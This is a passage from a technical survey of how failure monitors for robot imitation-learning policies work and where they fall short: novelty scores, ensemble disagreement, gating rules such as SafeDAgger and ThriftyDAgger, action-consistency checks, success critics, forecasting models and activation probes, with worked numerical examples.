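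Neither formula includes the task or a definition of failure, so any connection with failure has to come from other choices, such as the training data and the input. Römer and colleagues train their score on the policy's own successful runs, so small deviations that didn't prevent success count as familiar. They compute the score from the policy's embedding because the policy also computes its actions from that embedding. New wallpaper that leaves the embedding unchanged therefore can't change the action. In their tests, the average score was higher in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under changed ones, but an average doesn't show whether the score rose before or after the mistake. To reduce false alarms further, their full system raises an alarm only if a second score, which measures uncertainty about the next action, is also high.

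These choices have blind spots too. If the encoder discards something important, such as a thin cable across the robot's path, the score can't reflect it. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

### Errors that more data does not remove

In the analysis by Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner can copy any action it has data for, so with unlimited demonstrations it would make no errors. Many real policies can't reproduce the expert even then, because the camera doesn't show everything the expert sees, the network is too simple, or training stops short of the best fit. Such policies make errors even in states that the recordings cover thoroughly.

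*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car at a yellow light. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so a policy that receives its own previous action as input may learn to repeat that action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The recordings contain plenty of braking, so a novelty score may stay low well after the error.

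Spencer and colleagues isolate errors of this kind by assuming unlimited data, and they distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the set of policies available to the learner includes the expert's, so behavior cloning finds it. In the other two, some error rate $\varepsilon$ remains however much data there is. They differ in whether the expert also visits the states that the learner's errors lead to. The problem is in the "Goldilocks" regime if the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, and in the hard regime if the learner reaches states that the expert never visits.

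The table gives their upper bounds on the extra cost of behavior cloning, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. The last column follows from the coupling and the definition of $C$, not from their paper.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Extra cost of behavior cloning | What novelty can do |
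|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes, once the learner matches the expert | None | There are no errors to precede |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least $1/C$ times as often | $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$ | It may stay low even after the error |
| Hard | No | Not always | $T^2\varepsilon$ | It can rise, but only after the error |

For $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $C = 3$ and $u = 2$, the Goldilocks bound is 0.6 lost steps, compared with 10 in the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues showed that a learner with a simulator can remove the dependence on $C$ by giving more weight to the demonstrated states it visits most. In the hard regime, the learner needs an expert to label the states it reaches, as in DAgger.

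Novelty alarms can miss many errors in the Goldilocks regime. If no state comes up more than $C$ times as often for the learner as for the expert, the same limit applies to the set of states that trigger the alarm. Suppose that $C = 3$ and that an alarm based only on the current state is active in 0.1% of the expert's steps. It can be active in at most 0.3% of the learner's steps, or an average of 0.3 steps per 100-step run. At least 70% of the runs therefore have no alarm, however many of them contain errors. If $C$ is in the thousands, the limit is too loose to be useful, and the situation resembles the hard regime.

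It is hard to know which regime a real task belongs to. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in practice, but they place the usual benchmarks in the easy regime. On seven simulated control tasks, simple behavior cloning trained on 25 expert runs per task came within the expert's margin of error in nearly every case. Tests on such tasks would probably make novelty alarms look too good, since few of the errors would come from a poor fit to familiar states.

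### Which first errors novelty can precede

A novelty alarm can go off before the policy's first error if that error comes from missing data or a change in the environment, because the observation differs from the recorded demonstrations before the policy acts on it. When the error occurs because the policy fits familiar states badly, only a false alarm can come before it, and only by coincidence.

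As demonstrations are added, missing states cause a smaller share of the errors. Suppose that in 0.5% of runs the bend with the 20 obstacles has a patch of ice instead. The driver notices a faint glint and slows down, but the camera is too coarse to show it, so the image looks the same as that of a clear lane. The policy takes the bend at full speed, however many demonstrations it is trained on. With 100 demonstrations and a policy that guesses at missing obstacles, these obstacles cause errors in 3.7% of runs and the ice in 0.5%, so an alarm on missing states comes in time for 88% of the errors. With 400 demonstrations, the obstacles cause errors in only 0.18% of runs while the ice still causes them in 0.5%, so the alarm comes in time for only 26% of the errors.

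An engineer can roughly estimate the mix by comparing the policy's error rate on its training data with its error rate on held-out demonstrations. Errors on the training data can't come from missing states, but a large network may memorize that data, which would hide part of the misfit. The comparison also leaves out external change. If a new kind of roadworks appears on the bend after the recordings end, the old demonstrations won't include it, however many there are, and the novelty alarm becomes useful again.

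## The argument for watching the action the policy proposes

When a policy errs in a state that its recordings cover well, a novelty alarm will likely not fire, but the policy's own output may still give a warning. A policy computes each action before carrying it out, so a monitor can inspect the proposed action in time to block it. If the output at step 40 of the lane-keeping run is split between holding straight and steering right, an alarm that responds to the split can fire at the first error instead of 15 steps later.

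The $\alpha/p$ limit still applies to an alarm that watches the proposed action, so it is better only if doubt about the action is higher in the states where this particular learner is about to err. Researchers first tried the idea in gating rules for interactive imitation learning.

### Predicting the gap between learner and expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger that asks the expert for fewer labels. It adds a classifier that predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the learner's action is far from the expert's. A state counts as unsafe if

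$$\lVert a_t - a_t^* \rVert^2 > \tau,$$

where $a_t$ is the learner's action, $a_t^*$ the expert's and $\tau$ a fixed threshold. The classifier learns from states in which the expert's action is on record. During a drive, the learner steers as long as the classifier's output is "safe", and otherwise the expert takes the wheel. The steering angle ran from −1 to 1 and $\tau$ was 0.0025, so a gap of more than 0.05 was unsafe. About 22% of the initial training examples exceeded it.

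Zhang and Cho tested the rule in a racing simulator with a rule-based driver as the expert. With the classifier triggering handovers, a policy trained only by behavior cloning drove the three test tracks without fault. The expert was in control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. The frames the classifier marked as unsafe seemed to be those with other cars or sharp bends. Both were common in the recordings, so the classifier had apparently learned what was difficult for the policy rather than what was new to it. In one further run, they trained it to predict the gap a second ahead, since a human driver would need at least that much notice, and saw a similar trend.

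### Disagreement within an ensemble

A single threshold on the gap ignores how much room for error there is. Steering two degrees off the expert's line is harmless on an open road but may be fatal next to a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a second condition. Their learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task from the same data. It proposes the average $\bar a_t$ of the networks' actions, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of those actions measures its doubt. The learner may act only if

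$$\lVert \bar a_t - a_t^* \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_t^2 \le \chi.$$

They call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at every step, which is available during training but not once the robot works alone. The doubt rule needs only the networks, so it can still be used then.

Menda and colleagues compared the two rules by training ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum, with both thresholds set so that each rule let the learner act in the same share of states. The doubt rule let the learner act in states close to the training data, while the discrepancy rule let it act in more widely scattered states, including dangerous ones where learner and expert agreed by chance. In a second test, with a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced better learners for the same loss of performance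 while learner and expert shared control.

The doubt rule's success is partly a success for novelty detection, because the networks' outputs diverge from one another in states unlike the training data, so their variance behaves much like a novelty score. One difference is that an unfamiliar detail such as new wallpaper raises the variance only if it changes the actions the networks propose. Menda and colleagues acknowledge "the conflation of safety and familiarity" in their assumptions and hope to relax it. Treating familiar states as safe fails where the expert must often pass close to danger, as at a narrow gate, because such states are both familiar and risky. ThriftyDAgger, a later gating rule, adds an estimate of the chance of success. Menda and colleagues also note that the doubt rule alone permits an arbitrarily large departure from the expert's action in a sufficiently familiar state.

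### Handing control back

A gating rule also has to decide when the expert's turn ends. SafeDAgger asks its classifier again at each step, which can return control after one or two actions. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, kept the classifier for requesting help but not for ending it. While the expert is acting, the monitor can compare the expert's action with the learner's proposal directly, so it has no need to predict the gap. The rule is asymmetric:

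- The expert takes over when the classifier predicts a gap of at least $\beta_H$.
- The learner resumes when the measured gap falls below $\beta_R$, which is smaller than $\beta_H$.

On three simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues then had a physical robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per method. The robot never succeeded with behavior cloning alone, but it succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule for calling a human and eight times with LazyDAgger's. LazyDAgger needed more human actions than SafeDAgger (43 compared with 34) but fewer switches (21 compared with 53), so it saved human time overall if a switch took more than about 0.28 times as long as an action.

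Most of that gain came from longer interventions, since both methods request help in the same way. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the classifier did not trigger a request for help even though the learner's action was far from the human's. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures had the same cause.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, left the gate to a human, who takes over on seeing the learner enter an unsafe situation and keeps control until it is safe again. The learner is an ensemble, and a logger records its doubt at each takeover. Doubt here is

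$$d_t = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2,$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. For a policy that sets steering and speed, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared variances. The doubt threshold is the average of the last quarter of the logged values, because those came from the learners most like the finished one.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy at many points on a simulated road with parked cars close ahead. From starts with doubt below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From starts above the threshold, it had 7.5 and 12.1. So doubt separated easy starts from hard ones, but the test doesn't show when an alarm would go off during a run. An alarm set at the threshold may well come too late, because the threshold is based on moments when a human had already seen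 danger. The threshold is also an average, so the alarm would have been silent at some of the takeovers. Kelly and colleagues used it only to assess the finished policy and left automatic handovers to future work. In a small test on a real car, their policy had no collisions or road departures, compared with one collision and six departures for behavior cloning, though they caution that they had too little data for firm conclusions.

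### Five steering angles

An invented example shows what variance can and can't detect. Suppose five networks control the lane-keeping car. Each proposes the steering angle it rates most probable, and the car follows one of these angles at random. An alarm fires if the variance of the five angles exceeds 10 squared degrees. Negative angles point left.

| Situation | Proposals (degrees) | What the expert would do | Variance | Average squared error | Alarm |
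|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle missing from the recordings | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | −6 | 32 | 68 | Fires, rightly |
| A box that drivers pass on either side | −6, −6, −6, 6, 6 | −6 or 6 | 34.6 | 0 | Fires, needlessly |
| A thin cable that the camera can't resolve | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | −6 | 0.02 | 36.02 | Silent, wrongly |

The variance is higher for the box than for the unfamiliar obstacle, so any threshold low enough to flag the obstacle also flags the box. Yet an expert might make any of the proposals for the box. If the car followed their average, as in EnsembleDAgger, it would steer at −1.2 degrees and hit the box, and the alarm would be justified. EnsembleDAgger avoids this problem by assuming that the expert mostly has one way of acting.

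A network can also learn a wrong action from demonstrations of two valid routes. If half the drivers went left around the box and half went right, a network trained to minimize squared error learns the average, which is straight ahead. Five such networks would all steer into the box, with hardly any variance among their outputs.

The cable is a different problem. For a single correct action $a^*$,

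$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(a_i - a^*)^2 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(a_i - \bar a)^2 + (\bar a - a^*)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error, and the first term on the right is the variance, which a monitor can compute. The last term is the error that the five networks share, and computing it requires the expert's action. For the cable, this shared error accounts for 36 of the total 36.02.

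### Asking when plausible experts disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built a learner that handles the box correctly and, under strong assumptions, the cable too. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every possible action. Every candidate starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the action, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It ranks the candidates by weight and takes seriously the set $\Pi^\alpha$ of those that satisfy

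$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m,$$

where $w_n$ is the $n$th largest weight. Here $\alpha$ is a small number chosen in advance, not a false-alarm rate. The learner takes action $a$ with the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives it. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remainder to defer to the demonstrator:

$$\theta_t = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

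Suppose two candidates remain when the car reaches the box. If both give 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right, the minimum probabilities for the two actions sum to 1 and the learner never asks. If one gives 0.9 to left and the other gives 0.9 to right, the minima are 0.1 and 0.1, so the learner asks with the remaining probability of 0.8. The rule can distinguish between variation in the expert's choices and uncertainty about what the expert would do, which five networks that each report a single angle can't.

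The bound on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w^*} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $w^*$ the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Since the sum is finite, the chance of a query must fall towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether.

The central assumption is that the true demonstrator is on the list, which may be infinite but must be countable. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $w^*$, the true demonstrator stays in the set at every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w^*$. For $w^* = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this lower bound is 90%. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 raises it to 99% but makes the upper bound on queries a thousand times larger. The result that events rare under the demonstrator stay rare under the learner also requires the environment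 to respond to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the learner chose it.

These bounds are too large to be of much practical use. With three actions, $w^* = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 7 trillion. The rule can do much better than its bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, which makes $\alpha^{-3}$ alone $10^{42}$. The learner asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, nearly two thirds of those steps needed no decision, and the true agent was among the candidates. The researchers concede that assuming the true demonstrator is among the candidates is often unrealistic, because a computer model never matches a real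 demonstrator exactly.

### Policies that plan several actions at once

Many recent robot policies are generative, meaning they draw an action chunk at random from a learned distribution. A monitor can draw several chunks for the same observation and measure their spread without training more networks. Some of that spread is harmless, as with the box.

Action-chunk entropy is the second score in the alarm by Römer and colleagues, which fires only if the observations are also novel. Entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over different options. A simple version sorts the sampled actions for each of the $h$ future steps in the chunk into cells of similar actions. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples for step $i$ in cell $c$, the score is

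$$H_t = -\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

With cells two degrees wide, the five angles in the table have an entropy of 2.32 bits for the unfamiliar obstacle, 0.97 for the box and 0 for the cable. A threshold of 1.5 bits would flag the obstacle but not the box. But the result depends on the cell width. Entropy does not depend on the distance between cells, so five harmless variations in neighbouring cells score as high as five very different plans.

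Another way to allow for several valid plans is to check whether the policy keeps to the same mix of plans over time. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, do this with STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. The policy plans $h$ actions, carries out the first $k$ and then plans again, so the old and new chunks overlap for $h-k$ steps. STAC draws a batch of chunks each time and measures the distance $\hat D$ between the two batches over the overlap. A common choice is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

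$$\hat D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where the bars denote averages, $x$ and $x'$ come from the old batch, $y$ and $y'$ from the new one, and the function $k(\cdot,\cdot)$ scores how similar two chunks are. Suppose chunks that pass the box on the same side have similarity 1 and other pairs 0. If both large batches are split evenly between left and right, the distance is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. If the policy settles on the left, it is $0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$, and if it switches from all left to all right, it is 2. Settling on a route thus costs a little, but the successful runs used for calibration contain such moments too.

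The monitor adds up the distances from the start of the run. After $j$ comparisons, the score is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D(\text{old batch}_i,\ \text{new batch}_i).$$

Conformal calibration on the final sums of successful runs sets the threshold. The running sum detects mild jitter that never produces a large distance at once, but it can be slow early in a run. Suppose successful runs last 20 comparisons and add about 1 each time, and the threshold is 25. If the distance jumps to 4 after the fifteenth comparison, the alarm fires three comparisons later. If it jumps after the fifth, the alarm takes six comparisons, or 4.8 seconds for a robot that carries out eight actions per chunk at ten per second, and the robot has carried out several of those chunks by then.

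STAC also misses failures in which the policy confidently keeps to a wrong plan. Agia and colleagues therefore run it alongside a vision-language model, which uses video and text to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors detected over 97% of failures in their tests. One vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond. They argue that failures of this kind are less urgent, which is true when a robot stalls but not when it confidently sets a glass down beyond the edge of the table.

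Sampling whole batches costs computing time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the chunk that the policy produces anyway. With $H$ actions per chunk, $s$ of them carried out before the next plan, and $D_a$ numbers per action, their temporal consistency error is

$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D_a}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for time $t+i$. If the old chunk planned −6 degrees for the next two steps and the new one plans 6, the error is 144. With single samples, this can happen although both routes are safe and the policy's distribution hasn't changed. It isn't necessarily a false alarm, because a car that keeps switching sides will hit the box.

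The other feature, action chunk magnitude, is the length of the whole chunk as a vector:

$$\mathrm{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert_2^2}.$$

Huang and colleagues reason that normal progress consists of small, smooth movements and that oversized corrections often precede failure. But a swerve around a child is also large, so a large action alone is weak evidence of coming failure. A small network combines the two features with the elapsed time and a description of the task. It learns from complete runs, with every step of a failed run labeled "failure".

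On simulated tasks absent from its training, the probe's scores from the first quarter of a run ranked a failed run above a successful one 71% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures may be inflated if successful runs end early, because the first quarter of a failed run would then be longer. As a measure of disagreement, squared error did better than action-chunk entropy. Results on a physical robot were poor. In 24 recorded attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, the probe was right 11 times, counting an alarm in a failure or no alarm in a success as right. The two rival detectors were right one and five times. But an alarm that always fires and one that never fires would together be right 24 times, so at least one of them would be right 12 or more times and beat the probe.

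### When every network agrees on the mistake

The cable illustrates the main objection to action-based alarms, which is that models trained on the same data can all propose the same wrong action. Networks that share a camera all lack the information it misses, and they also learn the same bad habits. In the yellow-light example from Spencer and colleagues, five networks would probably all learn to keep braking, so their outputs would match even while the car braked for no reason. Repeated samples from one generative policy are no more independent, because they all come from the same trained network.

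More data may even make this worse, because it reduces disagreement among the networks along with the errors from missing states. The networks share more of the errors that remain, and neither ensemble variance nor a novelty score detects shared errors. An alarm that combines the two may therefore do little to catch the errors that matter most.

One reply is to train the alarm on mistakes instead of on agreement between networks. SafeDAgger's classifier learns from the measured gap between learner and expert, so it can mark yellow lights as unsafe even if five networks would agree there. Zhang and Cho also collected separate recordings for it, which matters because a network that has memorized its training data makes few mistakes on it. But their classifier works from features that the driving network extracts from the image, so neither the classifier nor the driving network can respond to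 anything those features leave out. ActProbe learns from outcomes and could in principle recognize a confident mistake that shows up in its features. In the cable example, however, the policy proposes the same small, steady chunk of actions as on a clear road.

Cohen and colleagues answer the objection by assuming that the true demonstrator is among the plausible candidates. At least one candidate then gives the shared mistake a probability no higher than the demonstrator would. An expert who sees the cable never steers straight at it, so the learner never does either without asking first. Five networks of the same design don't have this guarantee, because it is possible that none of them can represent an expert who sees the cable.

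A human gate does not depend on the networks. Kelly and colleagues point out that the human has information the learner lacks, so a person in the car might see the cable and take the wheel. But that person has to watch the road constantly, and the method is unsuitable where people can't recognize and respond to danger quickly. The takeover also adds a correction to the training data, but if the camera can't resolve the cable, retraining on that correction won't help the policy avoid the next one.

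## The argument for predicting the outcome before acting

When a policy is about to release a glass beyond the edge of a table, the scene may resemble the training data and every network in the ensemble may predict the same action. A monitor could still stop the robot by estimating what the action will lead to. If earlier runs include glasses that fell from the same spot, a model trained on how those runs ended can give the action a low chance of success before the gripper opens.

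The $\alpha/p$ limit also applies to this monitor, but training on outcomes directly targets the share of alarms that fall on runs where this learner would fail. If that share is 80%, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$, alarms could precede up to 40% of the failures.

### A critic that estimates the chance of success

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) designed a gating rule for tasks with bottlenecks, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth. These bottleneck states, like the narrow gate, are familiar but leave little room for error.

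Their rule uses a critic, a network that estimates how likely the robot is to reach its goal if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then continues by itself. If $K$ is the number of steps until it reaches the goal, the critic estimates

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{K}\right],$$

where $\gamma^K$ counts as 0 if the robot never gets there. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, a success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99, so the estimate $\hat Q$ is close to an ordinary probability. The risk of an action is $1 - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)$.

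The critic learns from recorded steps by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate and the target

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a goal state,}\\ \gamma\,\hat Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

States next to the goal therefore get values near 1 first, then the states before them, and so on back through the run. The recorded action may come from the human or the robot, but the target always assumes that the robot's policy $\pi$ chooses the next action. Training does not explicitly set the target to 0 when a run fails. For a robot stuck in one state, the target is 0.9999 times the critic's current estimate, so the critic may be slow to learn that a situation is hopeless. Hoque and colleagues argue that the critic only has to separate risky states from the rest.

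The human takes over when either the risk or a novelty score crosses its threshold. The novelty score is the variance of the actions that five networks propose. The engineer sets the thresholds by choosing a handover budget. A budget of 1% of steps puts each threshold at the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has visited. Because the budget applies to each signal separately, handovers can total 2% of steps. In the main simulation, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for visited states.

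A budget keeps the human's workload predictable, but it makes the threshold relative to the policy's other steps. A 1% budget would trigger requests for help at about the riskiest 1% of steps, whether the policy almost never fails or fails constantly.

### Removing risk or novelty

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a cylinder. Each interactive method started with 30 human demonstrations and then had 10,000 steps of shared control to improve. Hoque and colleagues also tried a block-stacking task and tested versions of their rule with one of the two signals removed.

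| Gating rule | Ring task, policy alone | Ring task, help available | Block stacking, policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 31 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger (the human decides) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 56 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
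| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 100 |

The results for the policy alone mainly show how useful the collected corrections were for training. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's training set contained 6,840 human actions, compared with 5,242 for the version without novelty and 3,623 for the version without risk, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

The trials with help available test the alarms more directly. The two reduced versions had equally good policies, but 18 of 20 runs succeeded with the novelty signal alone and only 12 with the risk signal alone. This is some evidence against the claim that familiarity doesn't matter. But the novelty signal also triggered 30 requests for help, compared with 12 for the risk signal, so the difference might shrink at equal alarm rates. Only the version with both signals succeeded every time.

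The same rule worked on a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. The policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on its own and in all 15 when help was available. In a study, ten participants each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger.

None of these tests measured whether the risk rose before the first error. In one state that the critic marked as risky, the ring was wedged against the side of the cylinder. The robot had by then misplaced the ring, although a person could still lift it off and try again.

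### Imagining the next few steps

A critic reduces the whole future to one number. Another approach predicts the internal representation that a network would compute from a future camera image, and then scores that prediction. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the next representation from the current one and an action. Their monitor alternates this model with the policy to simulate 200 possible futures of ten steps each.

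The monitor first checks whether the imagined states are far from the demonstrations. If they aren't, a classifier estimates whether they lead to failure, and the monitor calls a human when it has flagged five of the last ten states. If the classifier flags every state from ten steps before a failure, the monitor calls the human six steps before the failure.

After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 83% to 100% of runs on four tasks, compared with 58% to 88% for ThriftyDAgger. The researchers kept the number of interventions similar for both methods, though their method began with a round of constant human supervision.

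*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image encoder pretrained on internet video. A trained predictor takes the encoder's output and the policy's next action chunk and forecasts the resulting representation. A second network uses the sequence of forecasts so far to produce a failure score. The history matters because an object resting on the table is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted it. On physical robots, scoring each forecast separately ranked failed runs above successful ones only 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 79% to 93% when the score used the history.

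Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on three sets of simulated tasks, whose successful runs averaged 253, 1,484 and 8,557 steps. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78. The best rival method scored 0.88, 0.77 and 0.64. These figures use the alarm setting that gave each method its best result, so they are probably slightly too high. They also give full credit for flagging a failed run at its last step, so they show that Foresight recognizes failed runs but not how early.

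### How much the forecast adds

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built a monitor that makes it possible to compare a forecast with a judgment of the present. It first learns to compress the current image into a representation $z_t$ from which a scoring function $h$ can recognize failure. After freezing this part, a second network $g$ learns how the next $H$ actions, $A_t$, will change the representation. In simplified form,

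$$\hat z_{t+H} = z_t + g(z_t, A_t), \qquad r^{\text{now}}_t = h(z_t), \qquad r^{\text{next}}_t = h(\hat z_{t+H}).$$

Training penalizes the distance between $\hat z_{t+H}$ and the representation of the image that actually followed, as well as errors in the predicted risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold.

The main measure rewards early alarms. A failed run scores the fraction of the run still left when the alarm fires, or 0 if it never fires. A successful run scores 1 if there is no alarm and 0 otherwise. The final score gives the averages of the two groups equal weight, so a monitor that never fires gets 0.5, and so does one that fires at the first step of every run. The table shows the results for four robot policies on simulated tasks.

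| Policy | Present image only | Forecast only | Either alarm | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

The forecast beats the present image in every row, but by at most 0.014. To test whether the actions matter, the researchers retrained the forecaster for OpenVLA with every action set to zero, and its score fell from 0.683 to 0.520. This fall overstates what the actions contribute. The detector that uses only the image scores 0.671, so the retrained forecaster evidently made poor use of the image too. In another test, they gave the original forecaster actions from a different run of the same task. Its score fell to 0.618, but its error in predicting the future representation rose by only 7%.

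The two alarms catch somewhat different failures. In one test with 75 failed OpenVLA runs, both fired in 41, only the forecast alarm in 17 and only the image alarm in 4. Combining them also produces more false alarms. Each alarm had a false-alarm target of 15%, but together they interrupted 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%.

When ReAP caught a failure in OpenVLA's runs, it fired before the visible onset by an average of 8% of the run's length, or about 43 steps in a run of 535. A vision-language model estimated these onsets from sampled images, so they are approximate. ReAP's thresholds depend on how much of the run is complete, which a robot can only estimate during the run. With thresholds based on elapsed time instead, the score for the image alone on OpenVLA dropped from 0.671 to 0.535.

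### Probing the policy's own activations

A monitor can also look for signs of the outcome inside the policy. While computing an action, the policy's network produces activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers. A small network called a probe can learn to tell from these activations whether the run will fail. The probe makes no explicit forecast, but the activations contain much of the information the policy uses to compute its next action.

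*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a probe called VLA-TuG. It averages the activations for each camera and for the written instruction, then uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to turn these averages into a failure score. The probe also identifies the likely kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, which could help in choosing a remedy. It adds about 0.12 milliseconds per step.

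VLA-TuG differs from two earlier systems in how it labels training data. SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failure. FailureSpot concentrates on steps from the onset of failure onward. It starts with rough labels derived from the policy's actions, then uses exact times for the 15% of runs it is least certain about. VLA-TuG labels every step up to the onset as failure and discards the rest. Podolinsky and colleagues compared versions of these schemes, along with one that uses only a short window before the onset.

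Suppose the lane-keeping run lasts 100 steps and the visible onset is at step 70. With a window of 2.4 seconds, the schemes label it as follows:

| Scheme | Steps 1–45 | Steps 46–70 | Steps 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step (SAFE) | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| From just before the onset (similar to FailureSpot) | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Window before the onset | Success | Failure | Discarded |
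| Up to the onset (VLA-TuG) | Failure | Failure | Discarded |

Unless the two classes are reweighted, a well-trained probe estimates the probability that a step with given activations is labeled "failure", so the meaning of its score depends on how the steps are labeled. Suppose a slight wobble occurs four seconds before the onset of failure in 15 failed runs, and also occurs in 5 successful runs. If every step of a failed run is labeled a failure, the ideal score for the wobble is 15/20, or 0.75. If the failure labels begin only 2.4 seconds before the onset, all 20 wobbles are labeled successes and the ideal score is 0. A probe trained on the second set of labels learns to recognize failures that have begun or are about to begin, and to ignore the earlier warning.

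The schemes of SAFE and VLA-TuG give the wobble the same ideal score, so the argument for discarding later steps depends on how training works in practice. A bowl on the floor is much easier to recognize than a slightly wrong grip. A small probe with limited data can greatly reduce its loss by learning the obvious signs, and training may stop before it learns the faint ones. Podolinsky and colleagues report that replacing their labels with any of the others reduced early detection on one group of simulated tasks.

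Experiments with ReAP also suggest that labels affect timing, but they support a different remedy. When its image detector was trained with every step of a failed run labeled as failure, the alarm came after 95% of the run on average, counting missed failures as 100%. When the label instead rose steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end, the alarm came after 45%. The early steps of failed and successful runs often look alike, so labeling every step of a failed run as failure probably also raises the scores of successful runs, and therefore the threshold. VLA-TuG keeps the failure label on these early steps.

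Even VLA-TuG's labels don't train it to fire before the first error. Podolinsky and colleagues used a language model to mark when the error became apparent in the video, which corresponds to $f$ rather than $e$. In the lane-keeping run, steps 41 to 70 come after the first error but still count as before the failure. A probe can therefore learn to predict the visible failure from the effects of the first error, without predicting the error itself.

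### The need for failed runs

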